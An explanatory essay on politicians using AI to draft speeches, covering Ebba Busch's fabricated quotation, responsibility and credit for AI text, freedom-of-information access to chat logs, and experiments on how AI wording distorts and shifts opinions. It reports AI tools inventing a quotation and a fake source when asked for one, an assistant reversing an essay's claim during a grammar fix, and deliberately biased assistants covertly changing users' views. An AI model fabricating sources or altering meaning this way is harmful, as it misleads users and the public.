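On 27 June 2025 Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, spoke at Almedalen Week, an annual political festival. She read several quotations from Swedish feminists that portrayed men as violent or dangerous. She attributed one, which described men's power as something concrete that "crushes lives", to the left-wing journalist Elina Pahnke.

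Pahnke could not remember writing this and found no sign that she had. She asked Busch's party, the Christian Democrats, where they had got it, and in mid-August she described the problem in the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. That evening Busch admitted on Facebook that an AI tool had fabricated the quotation, and apologised to Pahnke and everyone who had listened, according to The Local's *Sweden's Deputy PM admits to using fake AI quote in landmark speech* (2025).

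Busch took responsibility for the words she had adopted. She apologised herself, and nobody suggested that the software should, but the quotation was still false.

Busch had more trouble explaining the error. When her team asked the AI tool for its source, it named a deleted tweet, with counts of likes and retweets, and a 2017 article in the magazine *Arbetet*. Busch concluded that the details about the tweet were apparently made up too. LLMs are known to do this. Unless the chatbot has looked something up, it answers a request for a source with the sort of text that usually follows such a request. Pahnke found a more plausible origin without the tool. Five years earlier, her colleague Tone Schunnesson had published a piece with a similar headline about misogyny.

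Busch called this "a completely new situation" for her team and promised that they would work differently. Niels Paarup-Pedersen of the opposition Centre Party was unimpressed, and said that anyone who knows anything about LLMs knows that they hallucinate, or present false statements as true. By 2025 a made-up quotation was indeed one of the most predictable mistakes an LLM could make. Busch's team could have avoided it by looking for the original or emailing Pahnke before the speech, rather than hearing from her afterwards.

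### What a speechwriter can do that an LLM cannot

If a speechwriter had invented the quotation, Busch could have asked why, and the speechwriter would have known. Speechwriters can also object to a claim before anyone delivers it, refuse to write it, or resign. Afterwards, the politician can dismiss them, and a court or committee can call them to testify. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a *Washington Post* report that ran in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, notes that a speechwriter "can be summoned or fired", whereas chatbots are products of the companies that US lawmakers are supposed to regulate.

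LLMs refuse some requests. The House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, which refuses to criticise parties or politicians when House staff ask it to. But this setting is the same for every office, and a staffer who gets a refusal can use another chatbot. A politician can also dismiss an LLM by cancelling the subscription, but that does not penalise it.

Scientific journals faced a similar question when researchers began listing ChatGPT as a co-author. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues explain in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that the standard rules for medical journals require authors to be accountable for all aspects of the work. An LLM cannot be accountable in this way, so *Nature* and *Science* refuse to list one as an author.

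An LLM can leave a more complete record of how a speech was written than a speechwriter can. A saved chat contains every instruction and draft word for word, while a politician's conversation with a speechwriter may leave no record. Speechwriters also forget things and protect their employers. Ted Sorensen, for example, disclosed his role in drafting John F. Kennedy's *Profiles in Courage* in a memoir published decades after the book.

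#### Politicians already blame their staff

A sceptic might say that speechwriters make little difference to accountability, because politicians blame them when something goes wrong. Joe Biden's aides took the blame for lines borrowed from Robert Kennedy, and Ron Paul disowned passages in his own newsletters. On this view, blaming an LLM would at least spare a junior employee.

A politician with a human speechwriter may still not be candid, but blaming an employee is risky because the employee may tell reporters a different story. A politician who blames an LLM avoids that risk unless somebody obtains the chat, but the politician or an employee still has to explain why nobody checked the text.

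The AI error in Anna Paulina Luna's office still involved an employee. In the summer of 2026 Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, proposed an amendment to the annual US defence bill. The summary her office sent appeared on the House Rules Committee's website with "11:25 AM" and "Claude responded" in the middle of it. A staffer had copied this text from Anthropic's chatbot along with its reply, much as Oliver's text had included a chatbot's remarks. Nobody delivered the summary as a speech, but it was part of the bill's public record.

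Luna responded quickly once a screenshot spread online. In a post quoted by The New Republic, she said that her staff had used AI to check the spelling and grammar of the summary, not the amendment itself, and that she had told them to be more thorough. She later told the *Post* that she was "not gonna knock him" for it, and that there was nothing illegal about "him doing a summary". Checking a summary is different from doing one, but the stray words don't show which happened, because a chatbot gives the same kind of reply in either case.

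The summary was later corrected, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1641*. Luna had broken no House rule. The House's guidance forbids staff to give a chatbot sensitive information about constituents, make deepfakes, or use AI to make personnel decisions or finalise legislation, but it allows AI drafting. Nobody the *Post* asked knew of a staffer in either chamber who had been formally disciplined for breaking its AI rules. Luna gave an explanation, but the only consequence was some embarrassment. That seems proportionate for a stray timestamp, which misled nobody about the amendment. The same lack of enforcement is less reassuring because it would also apply to a summary that looked fine but misdescribed an amendment.

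Individual offices can be stricter. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, lets her staff use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to generate final products such as floor speeches. Her office also makes unannounced checks. If one of her speeches contains a false claim, this policy should mean that a person in the office wrote it and can say where it came from.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

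In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines could create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for a harm only if they could have foreseen and controlled what caused it. A machine that learns from data can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could predict, so it might cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

An LLM's output is unpredictable in this way. Neither Busch nor the tool's developers could have foreseen that it would produce that particular sentence about men's power. But a draft harms nobody until someone uses it, and the speaker can read every word first, whereas a self-driving car can swerve before its passenger can react. Politicians who choose to use an LLM and then choose to deliver the result have had two chances to prevent the harm, so there is no gap in responsibility for the speech. Developers may deserve some blame if they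 exaggerate how reliable their product is, but the politician would still have a duty to check the draft.

A more realistic problem is that too many people are responsible. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) mention this problem, which the philosopher Maximilian Kiener calls "responsibility abundance", in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. A Canadian backbencher might read out a text from the party leader's office without knowing that a staffer had generated it with an LLM. The backbencher can then blame the leader's office, the office can blame the staffer, and the staffer can blame the chatbot. By the adoption argument, the backbencher answers to the public for delivering the speech. The office still owes the backbencher an explanation, and if it sends the same text to twenty members, it probably owes the public one too.

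Ordinary people seem reluctant to excuse a human who works with an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues ran four experiments in which about 1,800 participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Participants were not told which member was at fault. They gave a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI system than when it was another person, even when they had to imagine being that team member. The best explanation the researchers found was that participants thought the AI had less autonomy. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants also blamed the human more than the AI in a scenario that gave the human little agency, with average scores of 86.5 for the human and 57.2 for the AI.

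None of these participants were judging politicians, and a politician's case is less ambiguous than the bank's, so voters might well be harsher. But in the experiment in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), many mock jurors blamed an AI system when they could. When the researchers removed that option, the blame often moved to the user, the victim or both. Politicians who persuade the public to blame the software may therefore escape some blame themselves. The shift of blame to the victim is worrying because in a case like Busch's, the victim is a journalist who did nothing wrong.

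### Less credit for the same blame

Porsdam Mann and colleagues think LLMs affect credit and blame differently. Carelessness is enough to make someone blameworthy for a bad result, but to deserve credit for a good one, a person has to put in effort, show some talent or make a sacrifice. Someone who publishes an LLM's text after a quick look can therefore deserve full blame if it misleads people and very little credit if it helps them. They call this the credit-blame asymmetry. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), a review of the field, calls the argument influential.

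In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested whether the public agrees. They asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore about Robin, a fictional blogger who skims a post and publishes it. Some participants read that Robin wrote the post unaided, others that Robin used a standard LLM, and others that Robin used an LLM trained further on Robin's past writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

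Participants gave Robin less credit for a useful post written with a standard LLM than for one written unaided, by about 25 points in the United States, 19 in Britain and 12 in China. Using the LLM for a harmful post made no significant difference to the blame in the United States or China, but increased it by 11 points in Britain. A programming error spoiled the comparison with unaided writing in Singapore. One American participant explained, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

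These results fit the asymmetry well, although Robin is a blogger rather than a politician and everyone in the experiment knew about the LLM. Robin skims the post in every version, so the experiment mostly tests careless use. It can't show how people would judge someone who checked an LLM's draft properly and still missed a mistake.

Blame works the same way for politicians, who have even less excuse than a blogger because their words can affect policy. A politician who reads out an LLM's elegant paragraph deserves little credit for its elegance. But if the speech announces an unpopular tax that the politician thinks is necessary, they deserve credit for deciding on it and facing the public, whoever wrote the announcement. The asymmetry therefore applies to the writing, and to the thinking if the LLM did that too, but not to everything voters might admire in a speech.

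Presidents who use human speechwriters also take the blame for bad speeches but deserve only limited credit for the prose of good ones. The rest of the credit could go to a speechwriter such as Ted Sorensen. When an LLM writes a good speech, there may be nobody who deserves that credit, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues call an "achievement gap".

The personalised LLM may offer politicians a way round this. Participants gave Robin about as much credit for using it as for writing unaided, and several explained that the post drew on Robin's own earlier work. One Democratic staffer in Congress told the *Post* that his office was exploring something similar, giving AI his boss's past statements so that it could write in the same voice. But staff wrote many of the past statements that politicians could use this way. An LLM trained on those would draw on the speechwriters' effort, so the reason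 some participants gave for crediting Robin would apply to the speechwriters rather than the politician.

### When a prompt becomes a public record

A saved chat can help the public only if someone outside the politician's office can see it. Freedom of information laws, which entitle people to request records held by public bodies, sometimes make that possible.

The best-known request concerned Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had said publicly that he used ChatGPT. In January 2025 somebody asked his department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), for his entire history with the chatbot. DSIT refused in its *Response* (2025). Kyle's account contained both personal and official exchanges, and only the official ones counted as information he held on the department's behalf. Separating them in the full export would take more than 24 hours, the equivalent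 of the £600 limit on what a central government department must spend on a request. But DSIT suggested a narrower request, for a plain text copy of the prompts and responses from Kyle's use of ChatGPT as secretary of state.

Someone asked for that on the same day, and DSIT's *FOI2025-00120* (2025) records that the department released the text on 11 March. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*, which drew on *New Scientist*'s report, says Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should go on to reach a wide audience, and what "antimatter", "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. A data expert told *New Scientist* that the release could set a precedent.

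It hasn't led to routine disclosure. Three days later, somebody requested the official AI exchanges of four other ministers in the department, and DSIT's *Response* (2025) called the request "vexatious", a legal category that includes requests too burdensome to answer. It suggested narrowing the request to specific ministers, although the request had named all four. DSIT's *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* turned down another request because of cost, and suggested naming a chatbot, a minister and a range of dates. So a narrow request has a better chance, but people outside the department have to know roughly what they are looking for to write one.

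In Britain, freedom of information law covers both the prompts and the output when staff at a public authority use AI for work, according to *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search them, and it cannot withhold an answer just because the AI got something wrong. In practice, the authority may have nothing to search. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025), the ICO accepted that the Home Office probably held no information of the kind requested about its use of ChatGPT.

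Authorities can't always avoid the question, however. HMRC, the British tax authority, confirmed that it held information about its use of LLMs, then tried to switch to neither confirming nor denying it. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* reports that a tribunal compared this to forcing a genie back into its bottle and found no evidence for HMRC's argument that a yes or no answer would increase the risk of fraud.

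American states differ on how much of officials' AI conversations to release. In North Carolina, public records law covers both the prompts and the output when officials use AI for their work, according to UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. In Washington state, a reporter obtained thousands of pages of local officials' ChatGPT conversations, which showed them using it for tasks including speeches and talking points. WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026) contrasts this with Pennsylvania, where the state's open records agency largely sided with the governor's office, which had withheld employees' chats as personal working notes and internal deliberations.

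Kentucky's attorney general reached a similar decision about the Louisville mayor's office in *25-ORD-365* (2025). Under that decision, prompts count as notes, which the city can withhold. The output counts as a preliminary draft because city policy requires a person to review everything that AI generates. But the policy doesn't prove that anyone follows it. If an employee copied a chatbot's reply straight into a speech, the chat would be the best evidence that nobody had reviewed it, yet the city could cite its review policy to withhold the chat. The decision leaves open the possibility that an output could count as a final document in another case.

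Officials can also avoid disclosure by using personal devices. In April 2026 Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled 4–2 that officials need not disclose public business on their private email or phones, according to WVXU's *Kentucky Supreme Court rules officials can hide public business on personal devices* (2026). The case was about commissioners' messages, but the same reasoning would probably protect a speech that an official drafted with a chatbot on a private phone. DSIT, by contrast, treated Kyle's official exchanges as public information even though they were mixed with his private ones.

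These laws also do not cover many of the politicians who give speeches. Britain's freedom of information law covers ministers' official work but not the offices of individual MPs. The US federal law does not apply to Congress, so nobody could have used it to get the chat behind Luna's summary.

Even a published chat log may not show how much the AI influenced a decision. The one log that Pennsylvania released from its trial of ChatGPT shows an employee asking for a summary of an article on housing reform. Some ideas in the summary resemble proposals in the governor's later housing plan. The administration said the summary had not meaningfully influenced the plan. The log can't show whether that is true, because housing advocates commonly make the same proposals.

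### Tracing a false statistic

Suppose an opposition member, arguing against a cut to bus subsidies, tells parliament that 40 percent of rural bus routes have closed in ten years, when the real figure is 12 percent.

In the first version of the story, a speechwriter makes the mistake. Working in a hurry from a report that 40 percent of rural councils had lost at least one route, the speechwriter writes "routes" instead of "councils". A note at the bottom of the draft names the report. The member thinks the figure sounds high but doesn't ask about it. When the transport minister disputes it the next day, the member calls the speechwriter, who opens the report and finds the mistake within minutes. That afternoon the member corrects the record, gives both figures and explains how the error happened. The speechwriter gets an unpleasant phone call and is more careful with the next report.

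The speechwriter could also have invented the figure. If so, they would either admit it or be unable to produce the report, and the member would have good reason to replace them.

In the second version, an aide asked an LLM for a five-minute speech against the cut "with statistics". The reply included the 40 percent figure without a source, and neither the aide nor the member checked it. When the minister disputes the figure, the aide opens the saved chat. The prompt contains no figures, so the number must have come from the LLM, but the chat doesn't show whether the LLM garbled something in its training data or made up a plausible number. When the aide asks for a source, the LLM names an official-sounding report, just as Busch's team got a tweet and an article. The aide can't find the report anywhere.

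The member can and should still withdraw the claim that afternoon, but she can't give the right figure until somebody does the research that the aide skipped. She can honestly say that an LLM produced the figure and her office failed to check it, but parliament learns nothing about buses from that explanation. Reprimanding the LLM would achieve nothing, so any lasting improvement has to come from the office, perhaps through a rule that nobody puts a number in a speech without opening its source.

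That rule would have prevented both mistakes. If the chatbot had searched the web and linked to the report on councils, the aide could have caught the error before the speech as easily as the speechwriter. If the aide had deleted the chat, the member might never have learned whether the figure came from the chatbot or the aide.

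## Does an AI-written speech show what the politician thinks?

A politician can take full responsibility for a speech without believing any of it. When Bill Oliver said that his speech reflected his own feelings, he was also claiming that it was authentic. AI can add opinions to a speech that the politician doesn't hold. Even when the speech matches the politician's views, the use of AI can make it harder for listeners to tell that it does.

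### What political scientists mean by authenticity

Political scientists mostly study whether politicians seem authentic, which is easier to measure than whether they are. Simon Luebke, a communication scholar who reviewed this research in 2021, described authenticity as something politicians, journalists and audiences construct together. He identified four dimensions: consistency, intimacy, ordinariness and immediacy. AI wording affects each of them differently.

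Consistent politicians say much the same thing from year to year and audience to audience. An LLM without access to a politician's record may supply an argument that the politician has already rejected. Given the record, it could help an aide catch contradictions. A gap between how a politician writes and speaks is harder to fix. The Critic's *Politicians — stop using AI!* complains that politicians in Northern Ireland who used to post brief or barely coherent messages now publish erudite ones, and that some of them can't speak that way in person. The article names nobody, so its examples are hard to check, but voters could notice such a gap without AI-detection software.

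Politicians create intimacy by sharing personal details, such as a life story or private feelings. AI wording does little to weaken that intimacy if the details are true and the politician supplied them. If the politician supplied none, the LLM can only leave such details out or invent them.

Ordinariness means seeming down to earth, and small flaws such as typing errors can help. AI wording probably harms this dimension most, because LLMs write smoothly and readers tend to think that people who use them are better educated and richer. A gaffe can make a politician look human. Oliver's interim leader called his a human mistake, but many people who watched the clip thought it looked lazy.

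Immediacy is the impression that a politician is speaking spontaneously. Any script weakens it, so a prepared speech written by an LLM weakens it no more than one written by a speechwriter. AI does more harm when people expect unscripted answers, as they did when Rob Ashton, a candidate for leader of Canada's New Democrats, took questions on Reddit.

Valgarðsson, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Good Politician and Political Trust* (2021), used a survey of 1,881 people in Britain to study how much citizens value authenticity. Respondents rated the importance of 21 traits in a good politician from 1 to 10. The highest ratings went to being honest, being trustworthy, being genuine and meaning what one says, and the lowest to dressing well and having a presentable appearance and voice. To see which traits each person valued most relative to the others, the researchers subtracted that person's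 average rating from each of their ratings. They then looked for traits that people tended to prioritise together and found three main groups, which they called integrity, competence and authenticity.

Their group of authenticity traits is close to Luebke's ordinariness. It includes being in touch with ordinary people and understanding everyday life. People who prioritised these traits cared less about cleverness and looks. "Genuine" and "means what they say" were in the integrity group instead. People who distrusted politics prioritised authenticity more than others did. Politicians and journalists seemed to prioritise it less, though only 61 of the roughly 1,660 the researchers contacted replied.

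*The Good Politician* (Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in seven democracies, including Brazil, Germany and India. Respondents judged imaginary politicians with different combinations of attributes. Being in touch with ordinary people increased trust about as much as sincerity or a reputation for competence did.

Polished AI wording may make a politician seem out of touch, and it may lead listeners to doubt that the politician means what the speech says. A skilled campaign can fix the first problem by making the politician seem ordinary, but that gives voters no better reason to think the politician is sincere.

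### A speech as evidence of commitment

Suppose a backbencher gives a detailed speech about flood defences, and a listener wonders whether she is committed enough to keep working on the subject after it drops out of the news.

Before the speech, the listener thinks there is an even chance that she is committed. Of 100 politicians like her, 50 would be committed and 50 would not. Without AI, a detailed speech takes days of reading and writing, so 60 percent of the committed politicians would give one but only 20 percent of the others. That makes 30 speeches from committed politicians and 10 from uncommitted ones. The chance that a politician who gives the speech is committed is

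30 / (30 + 10) = 75%.

Now suppose that AI cuts the work to ten minutes, and the shares rise to 80 percent and 70 percent. There are 40 speeches from committed politicians and 35 from uncommitted ones, so the chance is

40 / (40 + 35) ≈ 53%.

With AI, the listener hears nearly twice as many detailed speeches but learns very little from each. The listener also learns less when a politician gives no speech. Without AI, a third of the politicians who gave no speech were committed, compared with two-fifths with AI.

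The speeches lose their value as evidence of commitment because AI mostly helps politicians who would not otherwise have given them. If AI had raised the share giving the speech to 90 percent of committed politicians and 30 percent of the others, committed politicians would still be three times as likely to give it, and a listener who heard it would still conclude that there was a 75 percent chance the politician was committed.

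Speechwriters had already weakened this evidence for ministers and party leaders. If a speechwriter had already raised the shares to 80 percent and 60 percent, a speech would have raised the estimate only to 57 percent, and AI would lower it by just four points. But many backbenchers have no speechwriter, so their detailed speeches used to be the strongest evidence, and AI weakens that evidence the most. Even a speechwriter's time is limited, and a minister who spends it on flood defences can't spend it on something else, whereas an LLM can write about flood defences and fifty other subjects in the same afternoon.

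Another reply is that a public pledge binds the politician whoever worded it. If the backbencher promises to vote against any budget that cuts flood defences, voters will punish her if she breaks her word. Uncommitted politicians therefore have a reason to avoid the promise even when an LLM will draft it for free, and the shares might stay near 60 percent and 20 percent. This argument works well for specific promises, but explaining why a river floods or expressing sympathy for the people who live beside it gives a politician no promise to break. Many voters will be satisfied with evidence of what politicians will do, but a pledge is weaker evidence of what they think, since they may keep it only because they fear the voters.

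### How AI changes readers' impressions

Listeners also draw conclusions from the wording itself. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured how AI changes those conclusions. They ran their main experiment in the summer of 2025:

1. They asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on three political propositions each, from a list of 100. For each proposition, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
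2. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek received the rating, the reasons or the paragraph, and produced a paragraph of its own.
3. The writers edited the AI's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, and then chose between it and the one they had written.
4. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 attributes. The researchers didn't mention AI to them.

The main comparison left out the 16 percent of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since they would presumably not have used the AI's version. With AI, readers' ratings changed by these amounts on a scale from 0 to 100:

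| What readers judged | Average change with AI |
|---|---|
| The writer's opinion | More extreme (+4.5), more confident (+7.8), less open to change (−0.8) |
| The writing | More informative (+23.4), clearer (+9.5), more relevant (+8.7) |
| The writer's manner | More optimistic (+9.6), friendlier (+4.5) |
| The writer's emotions | More hope (+9.1) and excitement (+4.2), less anger (−3.7), disgust (−3.5) and fear (−0.7) |

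Readers also judged the writers' backgrounds differently when they read the AI versions. The odds that they took a writer for a native English speaker rose about fourfold. If readers had been evenly split over a writer's own paragraph, about 80 percent would have taken the writer of the AI version for a native speaker. The odds that they placed the writer in a higher education bracket rose by a factor of 5.3, and in a higher income bracket by a factor of 4.4.

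A shift of 4.5 points in apparent extremity is too small to notice in a single speech, but all three models pushed most ratings in the same direction. Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions with what the writers said about themselves, and found that AI made the impressions less accurate.

Across the 20 attributes that readers rated on the 100-point scale, the average distortion was 10.5 points when the AI had only a number showing how far the writer agreed, and 10.2 when it had the writer's reasons. Readers may therefore get almost as distorted an impression of a politician who gives an LLM a list of points as of one who gives it only a topic and a side, even though the first has much more say over the argument. The distortion fell to 6.0 points when the AI was improving a full paragraph and 4.8 when it was rewriting one.

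#### Could the writers notice or correct it?

The writers edited only 23 percent of the AI's paragraphs, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred the AI's version to their own 63 percent of the time, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. Yet when the researchers asked about possible distortions, most writers objected to AI making their political opinions seem more extreme. They were much more accepting of AI making their writing clearer.

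Perhaps the writers didn't know that AI could overstate their opinions. The researchers tested this with 669 new writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a warning such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred it. Ignorance is therefore a less likely explanation, but a general warning doesn't show writers which sentence overstates their opinion, and writers find it hard to read a paragraph about their own beliefs as a stranger would.

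A third experiment, with 769 writers, tried to fix this in the software. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. In another method, the AI wrote several versions, and two other models, trained on the earlier readers' ratings, picked the one likely to seem closest in extremity to what the writer would have written. This cut the distortion in how extreme the writers seemed by 54.6 percent. But it made the writers seem less confident and less clear than the ordinary AI version did, and the share who preferred the AI's paragraph fell from 59 to 49 percent. That gives companies that want people to like their writing tools little reason to use this method.

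The distortions also seem to affect what readers do. In a game with real money, 802 readers could give up to 20 pence to a paragraph's author, in the hope of getting more back. They gave 1.6 pence more on average when AI had helped. In a separate experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs changed opinions by 1.4 points more than human ones. Both effects were larger for the paragraphs that AI had distorted most. (These readers knew nothing about the AI, and people who do know may react quite differently, as the next section explains.)

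Politicians have more at stake than the people in these experiments and might edit more carefully. Voters can also compare a speech with years of votes and interviews. But many politicians would like to seem more confident and better informed, so they have less reason to correct a text that has that effect. Ernest Bormann's old complaint that ghostwriters give audiences a false picture of the speaker applies here even if every sentence states the politician's real position.

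#### More extreme or more neutral?

Another experiment seems to point the opposite way. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an LLM as they liked. Essays by heavy users were nearly 70 percent more likely to stay neutral, and heavy users more often said that the writing was less creative and not in their voice. But only 27 people were heavy users, and they chose how much to use the LLM. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

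Both results could easily be right. Röttger's writers had settled on an opinion before the AI wrote anything, but many of the essay writers may have asked for help before they had one. An LLM might exaggerate a position it is given and stay neutral if it is given none. In either case, the text becomes a worse guide to what the person thinks.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked three LLMs to revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. One student had argued that the perks did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It dropped the "perhaps" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the argument no longer made sense. The LLMs had also received a human expert's comments on each essay, some of them about content, which may explain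 some of the changes in meaning. But a comment on an essay should not lead an LLM to reverse its main claim, and a politician who asks only for a grammar check may not look for that kind of mistake.

### Can the draft change the politician's mind?

AI can change a politician's opinion as well as the words. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that Jakesch had biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

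*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (March 2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, extended this work. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and an assistant offered some of them phrases in favour of it as they typed. Afterwards, those people favoured testing by nearly half a point more on a five-point scale than people who had written alone. Even the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions showed a shift. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less.

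The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks beforehand, on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty, and those opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Telling people about the bias didn't help, whether before or afterwards. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the shifts may fade.

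These assistants were deliberately biased, whereas a politician normally chooses which side the LLM should argue. The more likely risk for a politician is picking up new reasons and priorities, or becoming firmer in an existing opinion, rather than changing sides. The finished speech may then fit the speaker's opinions because some of them came from the draft. Human speechwriters can influence politicians in the same way, but a speechwriter doesn't usually write for hundreds of politicians in opposing parties, as a single LLM can.

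#### Is drafting how politicians work out a position?

Many people work out what they think by writing it down. As they write, they notice that two of their reasons conflict, or that they have no answer to an obvious objection. If politicians work this way, they skip some of this thinking when an LLM writes the first draft. The Critic makes a version of this argument when it warns of "intellectual complacency".

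*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that an AI assistant can influence what people write. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, replaying each session on screen so that the writers could explain their thinking. The assistant offered text whenever someone paused for about two seconds, often before the writer had finished forming an idea. Writers then turned to judging the suggestion, and built on it if they agreed. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Records of 1,291 sessions also showed that a topic was much more likely to appear in the finished essay if the assistant had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that writers had accepted.

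Politicians often have a position before anyone starts drafting, perhaps from their party, a committee hearing or years of talking to constituents. A member who has already decided to vote against a bill uses the draft to explain that decision. Ministers with speechwriters have also managed without writing first drafts, though the better ones argued with their writers about the text. Politicians could do something similar with an LLM by asking it for the strongest objections to their view.

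How politicians use AI probably affects how much it changes their opinions. In Williams-Ceci's first experiment, writing with the assistant changed people's opinions more than reading its arguments in a list. A politician who skims a finished AI draft and delivers it may therefore keep more of their own opinions than one who writes the speech sentence by sentence with an assistant, but the skimmed speech would still be worse evidence of what the politician thinks. None of these experiments studied politicians, so this is only a guess.

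The claim about drafting is most convincing when a politician has not yet made up their mind on the subject. A new member who must speak tomorrow on a technical bill may have no position except the one in the draft.

### Do opponents start to sound alike?

If politicians in rival parties use the same few LLMs, their speeches might converge. Röttger and colleagues found signs of this among ordinary writers. Readers' ratings of AI-assisted paragraphs varied significantly less than their ratings of human ones on 22 of the 29 attributes. The ratings converged partly because AI changed weaker writing the most. Writers who had seemed unusually unsure gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained fewer than three.

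Using different companies' models may not do much to preserve variety. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the essays' meanings numerically and found that all three LLMs moved them in the same direction, into a region that contained none of the human essays. Students' own revisions were smaller and went in many directions. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how this could build up over time. In its model, writers who keep using one shared assistant can each become easier to understand while the variety among them shrinks. Assistants adapted to each writer can preserve more of that variety.

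There is also evidence that LLMs can learn to sound partisan. In *ParliaBench*, Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025) trained five fairly small LLMs on British parliamentary speeches and generated about 28,000 new ones. Training improved the speeches on most measures, including how well they matched the intended party. An office that supplies its own material could probably avoid sounding like the opposition.

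An AI-written speech might still sound like any other speech from the politician's party. Koniaris and colleagues measured party fit by comparing each generated speech with the average of that party's real speeches. An LLM that scored well on this test would write a good Labour speech, but it might leave out a Labour member's unusual views.

Politicians' language also converges for reasons unrelated to AI. *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026) used a model to predict speakers' parties. Coalition partners grew more alike in their wording, while opposition parties moved away from the governing ones. Members who switched parties typically changed how they spoke. A politician's wording evidently depends a good deal on their party and its allies.

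Rivals who use the same LLM may well become more alike in polish, confidence and cheerfulness, but not necessarily in opinion, since Röttger's readers thought AI made writers more extreme. The rivals' speeches could then sound interchangeable in style but make their parties seem further apart than they are.

### A condolence, a budget and a second language

How much this matters depends on why people are listening. Suppose a mayor speaks after a fire has killed a family. The residents already know what happened, and they want to hear that the mayor cares and has thought about what to say. An LLM can write something suitable in seconds, so suitable words no longer show much care. The usual distortions could also do harm. If neighbours are furious because the landlord ignored their warnings, a draft with more hope and less anger would misrepresent both them and a mayor who shares their anger.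 Röttger and colleagues tested political opinions rather than condolences, so an LLM might adopt a different tone here. Its draft still couldn't include what the mayor had seen at the house or what the neighbours had said there unless the mayor added it.

The office defence of ghostwriting fits a budget statement well. The finance minister is speaking for the government, so AI wording barely reduces the speech's authenticity. Accuracy matters much more, so officials should worry about an edit that changes "may" to "will" in a growth forecast or makes an uncertain estimate sound confident.

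The case for using AI is strongest when a politician speaks in a second language. A French-speaking member of the Canadian parliament who has to argue in English may know exactly what she thinks but lack the words for it. Her unaided speech could convey her opinion less accurately than one corrected by an LLM. The Canadian Speaker's 1956 exceptions to the custom against reading speeches covered members speaking in a second language.

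She also runs a greater risk, because she is less likely to notice if a correction changes her meaning. She could reduce that risk by writing the speech in French first and asking a bilingual colleague to compare the two versions. Readers of the transcript may take her for a native speaker, although people in the chamber will hear her accent.

Her speech may also lose some of its feeling. Luc Berthold, a Conservative from Quebec, told The Canadian Press that AI usually fails to capture how he wants to express himself: "Quebecers, we have a lot of emotion ...". Röttger's readers found less anger, disgust and fear in AI-assisted text, but more hope and excitement.

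### Where politicians draw the line

Some politicians accept AI for research and little else. Scott Reid, a Canadian Conservative, used it during question period to find out which rule a noisy heckler was breaking. Looking up a rule this way doesn't mislead anyone about what Reid thinks. Elizabeth May, the Green leader, tries to avoid AI altogether, according to her party.

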